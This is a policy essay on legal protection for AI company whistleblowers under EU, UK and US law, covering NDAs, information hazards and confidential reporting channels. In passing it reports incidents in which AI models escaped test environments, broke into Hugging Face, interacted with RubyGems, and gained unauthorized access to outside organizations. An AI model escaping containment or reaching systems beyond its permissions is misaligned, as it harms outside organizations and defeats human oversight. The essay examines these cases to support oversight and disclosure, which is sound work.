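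Under EU whistleblower law, a breach can include conduct that is formally lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. If, for example, a developer split one training run between two subsidiaries so that neither exceeded that number, an employee could report this as an attempt to defeat the act's purpose, even if it arguably complied with the act's wording. California's section 1102.5 has no equivalent provision, so a Californian who reported a similar attempt to avoid SB 53 would have to argue that it was illegal.

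This part of the definition still doesn't cover a danger that EU lawmakers haven't addressed, because it applies only when a company defeats the purpose of an existing rule. The Directive lets member states provide more protection than it requires, so some employees may be better protected under their national law.

Employees can report to an authority without telling their employer first. They can go public if the authority hasn't taken appropriate action within three months of their report, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would probably lead to retaliation or have little chance of success. Only these exceptions would allow a public warning before a test planned for next week, and the employee would still need a breach to disclose.

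The Directive also combines protections that US law splits among several statutes. If an employee reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach, the company can't hold them liable under an NDA or trade secret law for a report that otherwise meets the Directive's conditions. Employees can't sign these rights away. An engineer in Dublin who sends the authorities a test log can therefore use the same law to challenge a dismissal and to defend against a contract claim or a trade secret lawsuit.

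### How the AI Act turns dangers into breaches

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk," which broadly means their capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

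The duty to mitigate is the most important one for whistleblowers. An employee who reports that a released model can help people make a nerve agent, and that the company has done little about it, is reporting a probable breach as well as a danger. Unlike many employees in California, they don't have to point to a promise in the company's own framework. A company that did its best and failed would have a better defense, because the act requires it to reduce risks, not eliminate them.

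eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* cites the European Commission's clarification that reports of AI Act breaches come under the Directive from August 2, 2026. Before then, an employee was protected only if the problem also broke another EU law on the Directive's list, such as one on product safety. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes an agreement in May to postpone some of the AI Act's other duties until December 2027. These concern high-risk uses such as recruitment software, and the delay doesn't appear to affect whistleblowing. However, member states apply the Directive through their own laws, and an employee whose country hasn't updated its law to mention the AI Act may have to argue about whether it is covered.

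The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has run an online reporting tool since November 24, 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*. Through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone professionally connected to a developer can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. Investigators can ask questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's identity. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the office should tell the person what it has done.

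Unlike California's attorney general, the AI Office has a clear mandate to deal with dangerous models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the office needs more resources and technical expertise to act quickly (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the AI Act about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. An employee who knew about such a failure today could report it as a straightforward breach. In May, that employee would have had to rely mostly on the tool's confidentiality, because the Directive didn't yet cover the act.

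### The 2026 inquiries and the research exemption

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). An employee in case A may know the answer better than the lawyers who write the company's reply. The company can be fined just for giving a misleading reply.

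On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

Both companies may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't cover what happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, who told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." Scannell thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

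A Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, saying that the AI Office won't enforce the act during testing but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The act's exemption for testing also excludes tests in "real world conditions." A model that has broken into another company is operating in the real world, but the phrase seems meant for tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the lab.

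Scannell has the better argument about a model used only in tests. The exemption is much weaker for tests of a model the company already sells, and it may be weaker for one the company uses internally. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points out that OpenAI, in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, attributed the broadest confirmed role to an internal-only research model, and argues that such models may still fall under the act. Apollo Research similarly argues that a company can trigger the act by deploying a system internally. If engineers already rely on an unreleased model to write the company's code, it is hard to call that use a test.

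Under the official's reading, the employee in case A would face the usual problem that the AI Office won't enforce the act while the barriers are merely weak, and a warning is too late once the model has escaped. But in September the Commission told Soares that developers' duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." The Directive protects people who are reasonably mistaken about whether a law applies. Until a court settles the question, an employee who relies on the Commission's statement should have reasonable grounds to report a weak testing environment, even if Scannell turns out to be right.

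An escape may not always produce a clear breach either. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face breach reportable under the act but warn that future incidents may not be.

### Cases A, B and C in London and Dublin

In case A, an engineer in London has to connect the weak barriers to a danger to someone's health or safety. If the model could reach only another company's source code, UK law may not protect the report, just as New York's might not. The EU definition of systemic risk is wider and includes threats to public security, so an engineer in Dublin wouldn't necessarily have to predict an injury. But the Dublin engineer's protection depends on the research exemption, which is unsettled and doesn't matter in London. Both engineers are better protected than a Californian who isn't a covered employee or can't foresee harm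 on the scale that SB 53 requires.

UK law fits case B, where an employee thinks a lawful chatbot feature endangers minors, better than any of the US laws except perhaps New York's and Illinois's. The employee needs evidence that the feature is likely to endanger at least one child. Suitable recipients include Ofcom, the communications regulator, which covers services under the Online Safety Act. Another is the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, a charity that is a prescribed person for child welfare but can't make a company hand over its data.

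In the EU, the case B employee must report a breach of law to be protected, but several rules could apply. The AI Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways that distort their behavior and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. EU consumer law also forbids unfair commercial practices, and companies may put only safe consumer products on the market, though it is debatable how far that rule covers a chatbot. Where it applies, this general safety duty gives EU employees protection similar to what section 43B gives British ones, because most serious dangers will violate it. If none of these rules fits, the employee in Dublin is in the same position as the Californian.

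Case C, where a company quietly breaks a promise to give a safety team 20% of its computing power, is the hardest for both UK and EU law. An underfunded research team doesn't clearly endanger anyone yet, so a British employee would probably rely on consumer law, which bans misleading commercial practices, and could report the broken promise to the Competition and Markets Authority. EU consumer law covers companies that claim to follow a code of conduct and then break a firm, verifiable commitment in it. The 20% pledge is firm enough, but a single company's pledge may not count as a code, and it would also have to affect what customers buy. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk fits case C better than UK or EU law does.

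An EU employee would have a stronger case if the company had told the AI Office that the team was receiving its 20%. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents. Breaking the code isn't automatically illegal, but it would be useful evidence that a company hadn't mitigated a risk.

### Remedies

A UK employee fired for a protected disclosure can win uncapped compensation, which could include lost equity, and needs no minimum length of service. If they apply within seven days and seem likely to win, a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying them until the full hearing. But the disclosure must have been the main reason for the dismissal, so someone whose report was only a contributing factor could lose in the UK even if they would have won under California's SB 53. Each side in a UK case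 also usually pays its own legal costs, whereas a Californian who wins can often recover them.

EU employees have the most favorable burden of proof. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified reasons. A Californian must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. Member states must provide full compensation and interim relief under their own laws, so how much an employee receives, and how quickly, depends on where they work.

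### Employees based in the US

Most employees of the leading US developers can't use these remedies. UK employment law requires a strong connection between the job and Great Britain. An engineer who lives and works in San Francisco wouldn't normally have one, even if the danger is in London. The national laws that implement the EU Directive generally have similar limits.

The AI Office lists no such restriction for its tool, so the San Francisco engineer can send it a report. But section 1102.5 covers only reports of violations of federal, state and local law, not of the EU's AI Act, and the federal trade-secret immunity probably doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials. The engineer's only protection would be the tool's anonymity. Leaving out trade secrets would reduce the risk of a lawsuit, but the company could still fire the engineer if it identified them.

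The Directive would protect a colleague in Dublin who learned of the same problem through work and sent the same report. When a company shares safety findings across its offices, some of its staff may therefore be freer to report a danger than the people who discovered it.

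## Would broad protection for safety disclosures expose dangerous information?

Broad protection could expose dangerous information if it covered employees who sent technical details to anyone they liked. Protecting reports about more kinds of danger adds much less risk, as long as the details go only to people who can keep them secret.

The main worry is information hazards, which are risks that arise when true information, such as a method for causing harm, becomes known. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent may produce usable instructions. A test of its hacking skills may turn up unfixed flaws in common software. Even a complaint about poor security could show a thief how to reach a model's weights. LawAI adds that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a competitor's weights and algorithms by hiring someone who had access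 to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research.

Employees can also misjudge what is safe to release. An expert on AI may not notice that one line of a test report contains the answer to a problem that amateur chemists have failed to solve. The more people know a secret, the more likely one of them is to make this mistake. If each of 1,000 employees has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous document is safe to publish, and they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Nobody can unpublish the document, but an employee who wrongly stays silent can often still speak later.

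The risk of exposing dangerous information is a serious argument against protecting every disclosure to the public, but it doesn't justify protecting only reports of illegal conduct. A log of a lawful test is no more useful to an attacker than a log of an illegal one, and officials who receive either can keep it secret.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Some company secrets do protect the public. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

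They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. But Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems to those standards and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. If an employee published the methods now, attackers could use them before most organizations had switched.

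The public still got a warning on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies didn't describe the flaws. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods. Operators can do that without knowing how any attack works.

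In July, Anthropic had published much more about other findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so attackers could not use the details against one.

Withholding details can cause confusion, though. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Even a vague warning can also help an adversary by suggesting that a flaw is worth paying to find. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside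 a few labs. Defenders therefore have to use whatever time secrecy gives them to prepare.

The episode also shows how an employee might misjudge a company. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. A researcher who saw one of the findings in August might have thought the company was hiding it from everyone. Publishing it would have been a serious mistake, but calling a suitable official would have done no harm, and the official could have said the government already knew.

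### Separating the warning from the dangerous detail

An employee can often leave the dangerous details out of a warning, just as they can leave out a trade secret.

| Danger | What a warning needs | What could help someone cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak testing environment (case A) | Which test to postpone, and evidence that the barriers may fail | The route through the barriers |
| Model that helps people make weapons | How much help testers think it gives | The prompts and the model's answers |
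| Poorly protected model weights | Who might be able to steal them | Passwords, network maps and unguarded connections |
| Weak cryptography | Which systems to replace, and how soon | The mathematics of the attack |

In case A, the engineer could tell an official, "On Thursday the company will test its best hacking model yet in an environment that a weaker model has already sent data out of. Someone independent should inspect it first." The official could ask for a delay on that basis. The engineer doesn't have to describe the route the data took, which an intruder might be able to use to get in. If the official wants proof, the engineer can send the log through a secure channel. Once the company has closed the hole, the log is much less dangerous, unless other developers have the same hole.

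Warnings about a product already on sale are harder to make safe. Even if an employee tells a newspaper only that a newly released model can help people make bioweapons, would-be attackers learn which model to try. The same warning would have helped them very little before the release. Once the model is out, the employee should tell officials first and, if there is time, wait to warn the public until the company has fixed or withdrawn the model.

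### Who decides what is secret

Robert MacLean, the air marshal who told a reporter in 2003 about canceled missions, won at the Supreme Court because an agency, rather than Congress, had made the secrecy rule he broke. The federal whistleblower law doesn't protect public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law" or that reveal information an executive order requires to stay secret for national defense or foreign affairs, which covers most classified material. Federal employees can still take such information to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog).

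MacLean's information wasn't classified, but the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) own regulations barred its release as "sensitive security information." In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that a regulation isn't a "law" for this purpose. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Congress repeatedly wrote "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section but only "law" here. If regulations counted, an agency could escape the whistleblower law by issuing a regulation against all whistleblowing.

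The government also relied on a statute that required the TSA to ban disclosures if the agency decided they would harm transportation security. Roberts replied that the statute itself prohibited nothing, because it left that decision to the agency. He pointed out that even the government's lawyers didn't think it required a ban on saying that marshals would be missing from important flights, as long as nobody specified which flights.

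Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissented. She argued that Congress had ordered the agency to keep harmful information secret and couldn't be expected to identify every document itself. In her view, the ruling left important decisions "to the whims of individual employees." The government had similarly objected that each of the TSA's 60,000 employees could decide what to reveal, probably without knowing everything behind the agency's decisions. Roberts called these concerns legitimate but left them to Congress and the President, who could each create a new exception.

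The ruling interprets a law for federal employees, so it doesn't free anyone from a company's NDA. But lawmakers could borrow its distinction. Like the TSA's regulations, an AI company's confidentiality policy comes from the organization that an employee may want to report. If the policy determined which warnings the law protects, the company could prevent warnings by labeling every safety test secret. Lawmakers could instead list what nobody may publish, such as model weights and working instructions for biological weapons, and protect other warnings about danger however the company labels the information. Sotomayor's point would still apply, since someone would have to decide whether a particular log contains weapon instructions. A court or public agency should make that decision rather than the company.

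### How intelligence agencies handle secret reports

Congress has exempted the CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies from the law that MacLean relied on. Their employees have separate protections, which also cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The main difference is that employees must report to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general, a senior official or one of the intelligence committees in Congress. People who handle some of the government's most dangerous secrets therefore have protection for reporting lawful dangers that most AI employees in California lack.

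An intelligence employee who wants Congress to hear about an "urgent concern" involving classified information normally starts with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Otherwise, the employee may approach the committees directly but must follow instructions for doing so securely.

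A 2019 complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president tested this process. The inspector general found it credible, but the acting director of national intelligence, relying on legal advice, didn't forward it on time. The inspector general then told the committees that the complaint existed without revealing what was in it, so they knew about it despite the delay. They received the complaint about two weeks later, after a public fight.

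Lawmakers protecting AI whistleblowers should copy the intelligence whistleblower laws' choice of who can receive disclosures more closely than their remedies, because intelligence employees who suffer retaliation generally can't sue and have to rely on investigations inside the government.

### A confidential channel for AI employees

SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed U.S. Senate bill, limit protection to reports made to official recipients. This keeps most secrets out of the newspapers but doesn't guarantee that officials will keep them secure. The U.S. Senate bill would protect a report to any member of Congress, but it has no rules on how the recipient must store or share the information. An employee could arguably email a jailbreak for a dangerous model to all 535 congressional offices and still be protected.

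LawAI would prefer a designated office, ideally one already experienced in handling sensitive information about AI security. Its staff would need security clearances and technical knowledge, and its computers would need to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency able to red-team the best models. But the NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it may sometimes prefer to exploit a flaw quietly rather than get it fixed. A civilian office that borrowed NSA specialists would have less of this conflict.

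The office's files should also be exempt from public-records requests, or a competitor could get them by asking. California and Illinois already have exemptions for covered employees' reports. But an exemption alone may not be enough because, as Roberts explained in MacLean's case, an agency doesn't have to release exempt information but may still have discretion to do so. A good law would forbid officials to release hazardous details while requiring them to publish how many reports they received, what kinds of danger the reports described and how they responded.

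Redaction would let a report reach more people safely. In case A, the office's specialists could read the full log, and legislators could get a version that described the risk but left out the route through the barriers. The specialists should prepare that version, since the engineer may not recognize every dangerous detail and the company may want to remove embarrassing ones too.

Staged disclosure keeps some information secret only temporarily. Researchers who find software flaws commonly tell the maker first and publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. An AI office could receive the full evidence immediately, give the company a deadline, issue a general warning if the company missed it, and release the details only after the danger had passed. The deadline has to suit the danger. A 90-day wait is useless if a dangerous test is next week, but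 90 days may be too short to replace cryptography across the internet. Some details, such as instructions for a biological weapon, should never be published.

### When silence makes security worse

Secrecy protects the public only if the company can keep its secrets. VandeHei reports that the administration asked AI labs to pause their work on breaking encryption, and that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has disputed reports that it requested a pause. Either way, the risk of theft depends on the labs' security, and employees often know more about its weak points than outsiders do.

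Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had tried to report such weak points in 2023. He said he wrote an internal memo describing the company's security as "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets, and that colleagues and some leaders mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so.

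OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He says the leak was a document about preparing for artificial general intelligence, which he shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He says sharing documents this way was normal at the time. When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was no secret, because the company had already announced a four-year plan for Superalignment. He also says OpenAI told him that the earlier warning over the security memo was why it fired him instead of just warning him.

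OpenAI denies this. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) quotes a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, who said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation." According to CryptoSlate, she also disputed his description of OpenAI's security, including an incident that she said the company had dealt with and shared with the board before he joined. She and Aschenbrenner may have meant different incidents, since the one he described happened after he wrote his memo. The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI fired him.

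California law in 2023 probably didn't protect the memo, because weak security broke no obvious law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would come much closer to protecting it, because its category for security vulnerabilities covers the kind of weakness Aschenbrenner described. If his account is right, the memo contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. The Act still wouldn't protect sharing the other document with outside researchers.

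Even this bill has a gap that could have mattered to him. It protects internal reports made to someone with supervisory authority over the employee, or to someone "working for the employer" who can address the problem. An outside board member doesn't clearly fit either description. Courts might well decide that the board supervises everyone, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "director." Reports to a company's own board should be the easiest to protect, because they are about the safest way to disclose a security flaw.

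### Conflicts that a good channel can't remove

If the designated office can only write letters, the company can ignore them. The engineer in case A may then have to choose between a vague public warning that the company can deny and a convincing one that would help an intruder. Better secrecy rules don't solve that problem, but a specialist at the office could partly solve it by stating publicly that they had seen the evidence and found it credible, much as the inspector general did in 2019.

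The office would also become a target, because one successful break-in could expose the most sensitive information from several companies at once. The office could reduce the damage by inspecting such evidence at the company and keeping no copy, but then the company would have to preserve the evidence and let the inspectors in.

The hardest cases arise when the government is involved in the danger. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without making this public. An employee might think that officials had wrongly approved another model, and the agency that approved it would be a poor judge of that complaint. The employee needs a second cleared recipient, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general from outside the agency. If both recipients fail, going public may be the only way to warn anyone, and the employee may be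 unable to tell whether the officials ignored the danger or knew something the employee didn't.

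## Do employees stay silent even when a clause cannot be enforced?

Employees often stay silent anyway, judging by research on noncompete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor. Many employees turn down jobs because of these clauses even in states whose courts won't enforce them. NDAs and nondisparagement clauses probably have a similar effect, but the evidence is less direct, and none of the main studies was specifically about AI employees with safety concerns.

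The research is relevant only to disclosures that the law already allows. A product engineer in San Francisco who stays silent about a legal but dangerous practice may understand the law correctly, because the NDA may be enforceable. But if an NDA keeps a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk, the company benefits from a restriction that SB 53 forbids it to impose.

### Noncompetes in states that don't enforce them

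Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, surveyed about 11,500 US workers. Those with noncompetes changed jobs less often and were less likely to join a competitor when they did, both in states that enforce noncompetes and in states that don't. The study found no sign that they searched less or received fewer offers, but they differed in whether they accepted them. Employees with unenforceable noncompetes frequently cited the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor, and their beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit helped predict who cited it.

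The survey can't fully separate the effect of the clause from the effect of the kind of job that comes with one. But it would be odd for so many employees to blame the clause for staying if noncompetes just happened to be common in jobs that people rarely leave.

Many employees misunderstand the law. According to a Jotwell review of a later study by two of the same researchers, about 70% of employees in states that don't enforce noncompetes think their state does. Employers do little to correct them, and a company that knows it would lose in court has more reason to remind employees of the clause. Among employees with an offer from a competitor, 71% of those with an unenforceable noncompete got a reminder about it from their employer, compared with about a third of similar employees in different situations.

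An employee at an AI company deciding whether to report a danger faces a similar contract but different stakes. Someone who ignores a noncompete usually gets a better job, whereas a whistleblower usually gets nothing, so a smaller fear may be enough to stop the whistleblower. But someone who thinks a model could kill people has a stronger motive than someone who wants a raise. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

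### What happened when states narrowed NDAs

In 2019 and 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied how these laws affected reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. It compared industries that use NDAs heavily with industries that use them less, before and after the laws, and then made the same comparison in states that hadn't changed their rules.

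*How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works, reports the researchers' revised figures. Average ratings fell by about 6%, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The section of each review on the employer's faults grew by about 8%, while the section on its merits stayed the same length. The 2022 version also found that reviewers became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation.

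This study mainly shows that employees speak more when the law changes, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to change it again. It also gives some support to the claim that unenforceable clauses silence employees, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Courts could already refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA that hid a crime, and the new laws made that protection clearer and put it in the news. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effect on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs.

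In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) counted business articles from 2018 to 2021 about companies headquartered in the three states. After the laws, these companies also got more negative coverage than companies elsewhere, and more articles about them cited employees as sources. The increase was in coverage of subjects such as lawsuits and social responsibility, while coverage of earnings and other financial news didn't change.

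Two details of that study are discouraging for AI safety. First, the laws left NDAs in force for trade secrets and other lawful business information, which would include a lawful but dangerous AI test. Financial news did not change, which suggests that employees did not start sharing other confidential information once they could talk about misconduct. Second, the increase came from companies with many employees, where it is harder to work out who spoke. Even at a large AI company, only three people may have seen a particular test log, so anyone who spoke about it could be easy to identify.

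The closest evidence on safety reports comes from *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang). After states narrowed NDAs, whistleblowers there prompted significantly more inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Injuries then fell at the inspected sites but rose at the same companies' sites in other states. These whistleblowers reported physical danger to a regulator, as an employee at an AI company might. But OSHA has rules and inspectors for the hazards they reported, and there are no such rules or inspectors for most AI dangers.

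### What GAO heard

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organizations for its report on NDAs and whistleblowing, *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). The organizations included Whistleblower Aid and the Society for Corporate Compliance and Ethics. Most of the specialists said that overly restrictive or unclear NDAs deter reports. They explained that courts probably won't enforce a very broad NDA, but that employees may not know this.

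Sayidali and colleagues describe this as a finding that unenforceable NDAs chill reporting. That is a little too strong, because GAO didn't survey employees or measure how many stayed silent. It reported what experienced people told it, and some of them work for groups that represent whistleblowers. Their accounts are still useful because they talk to people who considered reporting and decided not to, whom a survey of known whistleblowers would miss.

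The most concrete evidence came from FTC officials, who told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate with investigations, or had cooperated only partly, because of an NDA. Others agreed to talk but told the company first, since some NDAs require employees to report any contact with law enforcement. This gave the company time to prepare its answers. An AI company with a week's notice could similarly fix a testing environment before an official asked to see it. That might be good for safety, but it would make the employee's report look mistaken.

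### Why a void clause still deters people

Employees stay silent partly because they don't know the law. But even an employee who knows that a clause is void may not want to pay a lawyer to prove it.

Suppose an engineer wants to make a protected report and thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will sue. Defending the lawsuit would cost the engineer an unrecoverable $300,000. The engineer's lawyer thinks the company has only a 10% chance of winning, but a loss would cost another $2 million. The expected cost of reporting is 20% of $500,000, or $100,000. Now suppose Congress voids the clause so clearly that the company can't win. The expected cost falls only to $60,000, because most of it came from defending the lawsuit. A law that made the company less likely to sue or threaten to sue would do more. If the clause were void and the chance of a lawsuit also fell to 5%, the expected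 cost would be $15,000.

A carve-out for unlawful conduct adds another difficulty, because employees must judge whether the conduct is unlawful before they can speak. A victim of harassment can often do that fairly easily. But the engineer in case A, who worries about a weak testing environment, may be an expert on containment and still not know whether a statute covers the problem. Two of the specialists GAO interviewed said the cost of legal advice alone can deter people.

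Under a carve-out for substantial and specific dangers, the engineer would face a question closer to their own expertise. The standard would still be vague, but an engineer can estimate how likely a model is to escape and what it could damage.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

The SEC has tried to address the clauses themselves through Rule 21F-17, which it adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

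The SEC can fine a company for wording that could deter employees from reporting, even without finding anyone who stayed silent. In its first such case, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped from reporting, and of no occasion when KBR had enforced it.

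The rule also applies to private companies, including AI developers that haven't listed their shares. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. The agreements expressly let former employees report to government agencies but made them give up any whistleblower award. The anonymous whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 relied on the same rule.

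GAO reported that, as of November 2024, the SEC had brought 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reporting, including 11 in fiscal year 2024, more than in any earlier year. The largest penalty, $18 million, came in January 2024 and involved clients rather than employees. J.P. Morgan Securities had asked brokerage clients who received settlements to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency first.

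The SEC brought at least one more case in January 2025, when the hedge fund Two Sigma settled charges that included making departing employees state that they hadn't filed a complaint with any agency. The same month, the Justice Department warned that when antitrust prosecutors decide on charges and recommend sentences, they may count it against a company if its NDAs deter reports, according to a law firm's note, O'Melveny's *DOJ and OSHA Target NDAs that Undermine Whistleblower Protection Laws* (2025). The SEC's leadership has changed since then, and GAO's count ends too early to show whether the SEC has kept up its 2024 pace.

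A law that only voids a clause gives the company little reason to remove it. The company benefits if the clause frightens one employee in 50 into silence, and if another employee challenges it, the worst outcome is usually that a judge refuses to enforce it. Under the SEC's rule, by contrast, the agency can fine the company for the clause before anyone challenges it in court.

The FTC's experience shows the weakness of only declaring a clause unenforceable. In 2023 its competition staff said that contract terms that impede investigations are unenforceable, but GAO doesn't list the FTC among the agencies that act against such terms. FTC officials still meet people who think their NDAs forbid them to talk. The comparison with the SEC is imperfect because the SEC also pays large awards to whistleblowers, which gives people another reason to come forward.

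California's Silenced No More Act makes it an unlawful employment practice to use a term the Act forbids. But the state will rarely learn of a violation unless an employee complains, and employees who think the term is valid won't complain.

### An AI version of the rule

Gitau and colleagues would add a similar ban to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Under their draft, a company couldn't impose, maintain, enforce or threaten to enforce an agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict such activity." The word "maintain" is useful because it would require the company to correct contracts that employees signed years ago. The test also depends on how an employee would read the agreement, so a company couldn't defend a frightening clause by pointing to a narrow reading that only its lawyers would think of.

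The bill protects reports of substantial and specific dangers, so this ban would too. To comply, a company would probably add a sentence telling employees that they may report such a danger to the government. That would improve on the sentence California requires, which mentions only unlawful conduct.

The draft doesn't say where the new ban would go, a weakness Congress could fix. The draft's civil penalty applies to violations of "subsection (a)," the bill's ban on retaliation. If Congress put the new ban in a different subsection, a company that wrote an illegal NDA but never punished anyone might owe nothing.

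The other weakness is the choice of enforcer. The Department of Labor would impose the penalties, and OSHA handles most of its whistleblower work. OSHA officials told GAO that they don't act directly against a restrictive NDA unless an employer uses it to retaliate. They do refuse to approve settlements that would stop someone from reporting to the government, so they have some experience reading these clauses. But someone would have to ask AI companies for their contracts and look for bad ones, as the SEC did, and OSHA would need staff and instructions to do that.

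Employers could reasonably object to the word "discourage," which also appears in the draft. A manager who says "please tell us before you call the attorney general" may be trying to fix a problem quickly, and it isn't obvious that the law should punish that. "Impede" and "restrict" would cover the contracts the proposal is mainly about.

### Would more notices and penalties change anything?

Telling employees that a clause is unenforceable probably does not remove all of its influence. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) told employees whether their noncompetes were enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable noncompete still seemed to affect their decisions about new jobs. Some may have doubted the information, and others may have feared a lawsuit anyway or disliked breaking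 a promise. SB 53's notices to employees about their rights may have similarly limited effects.

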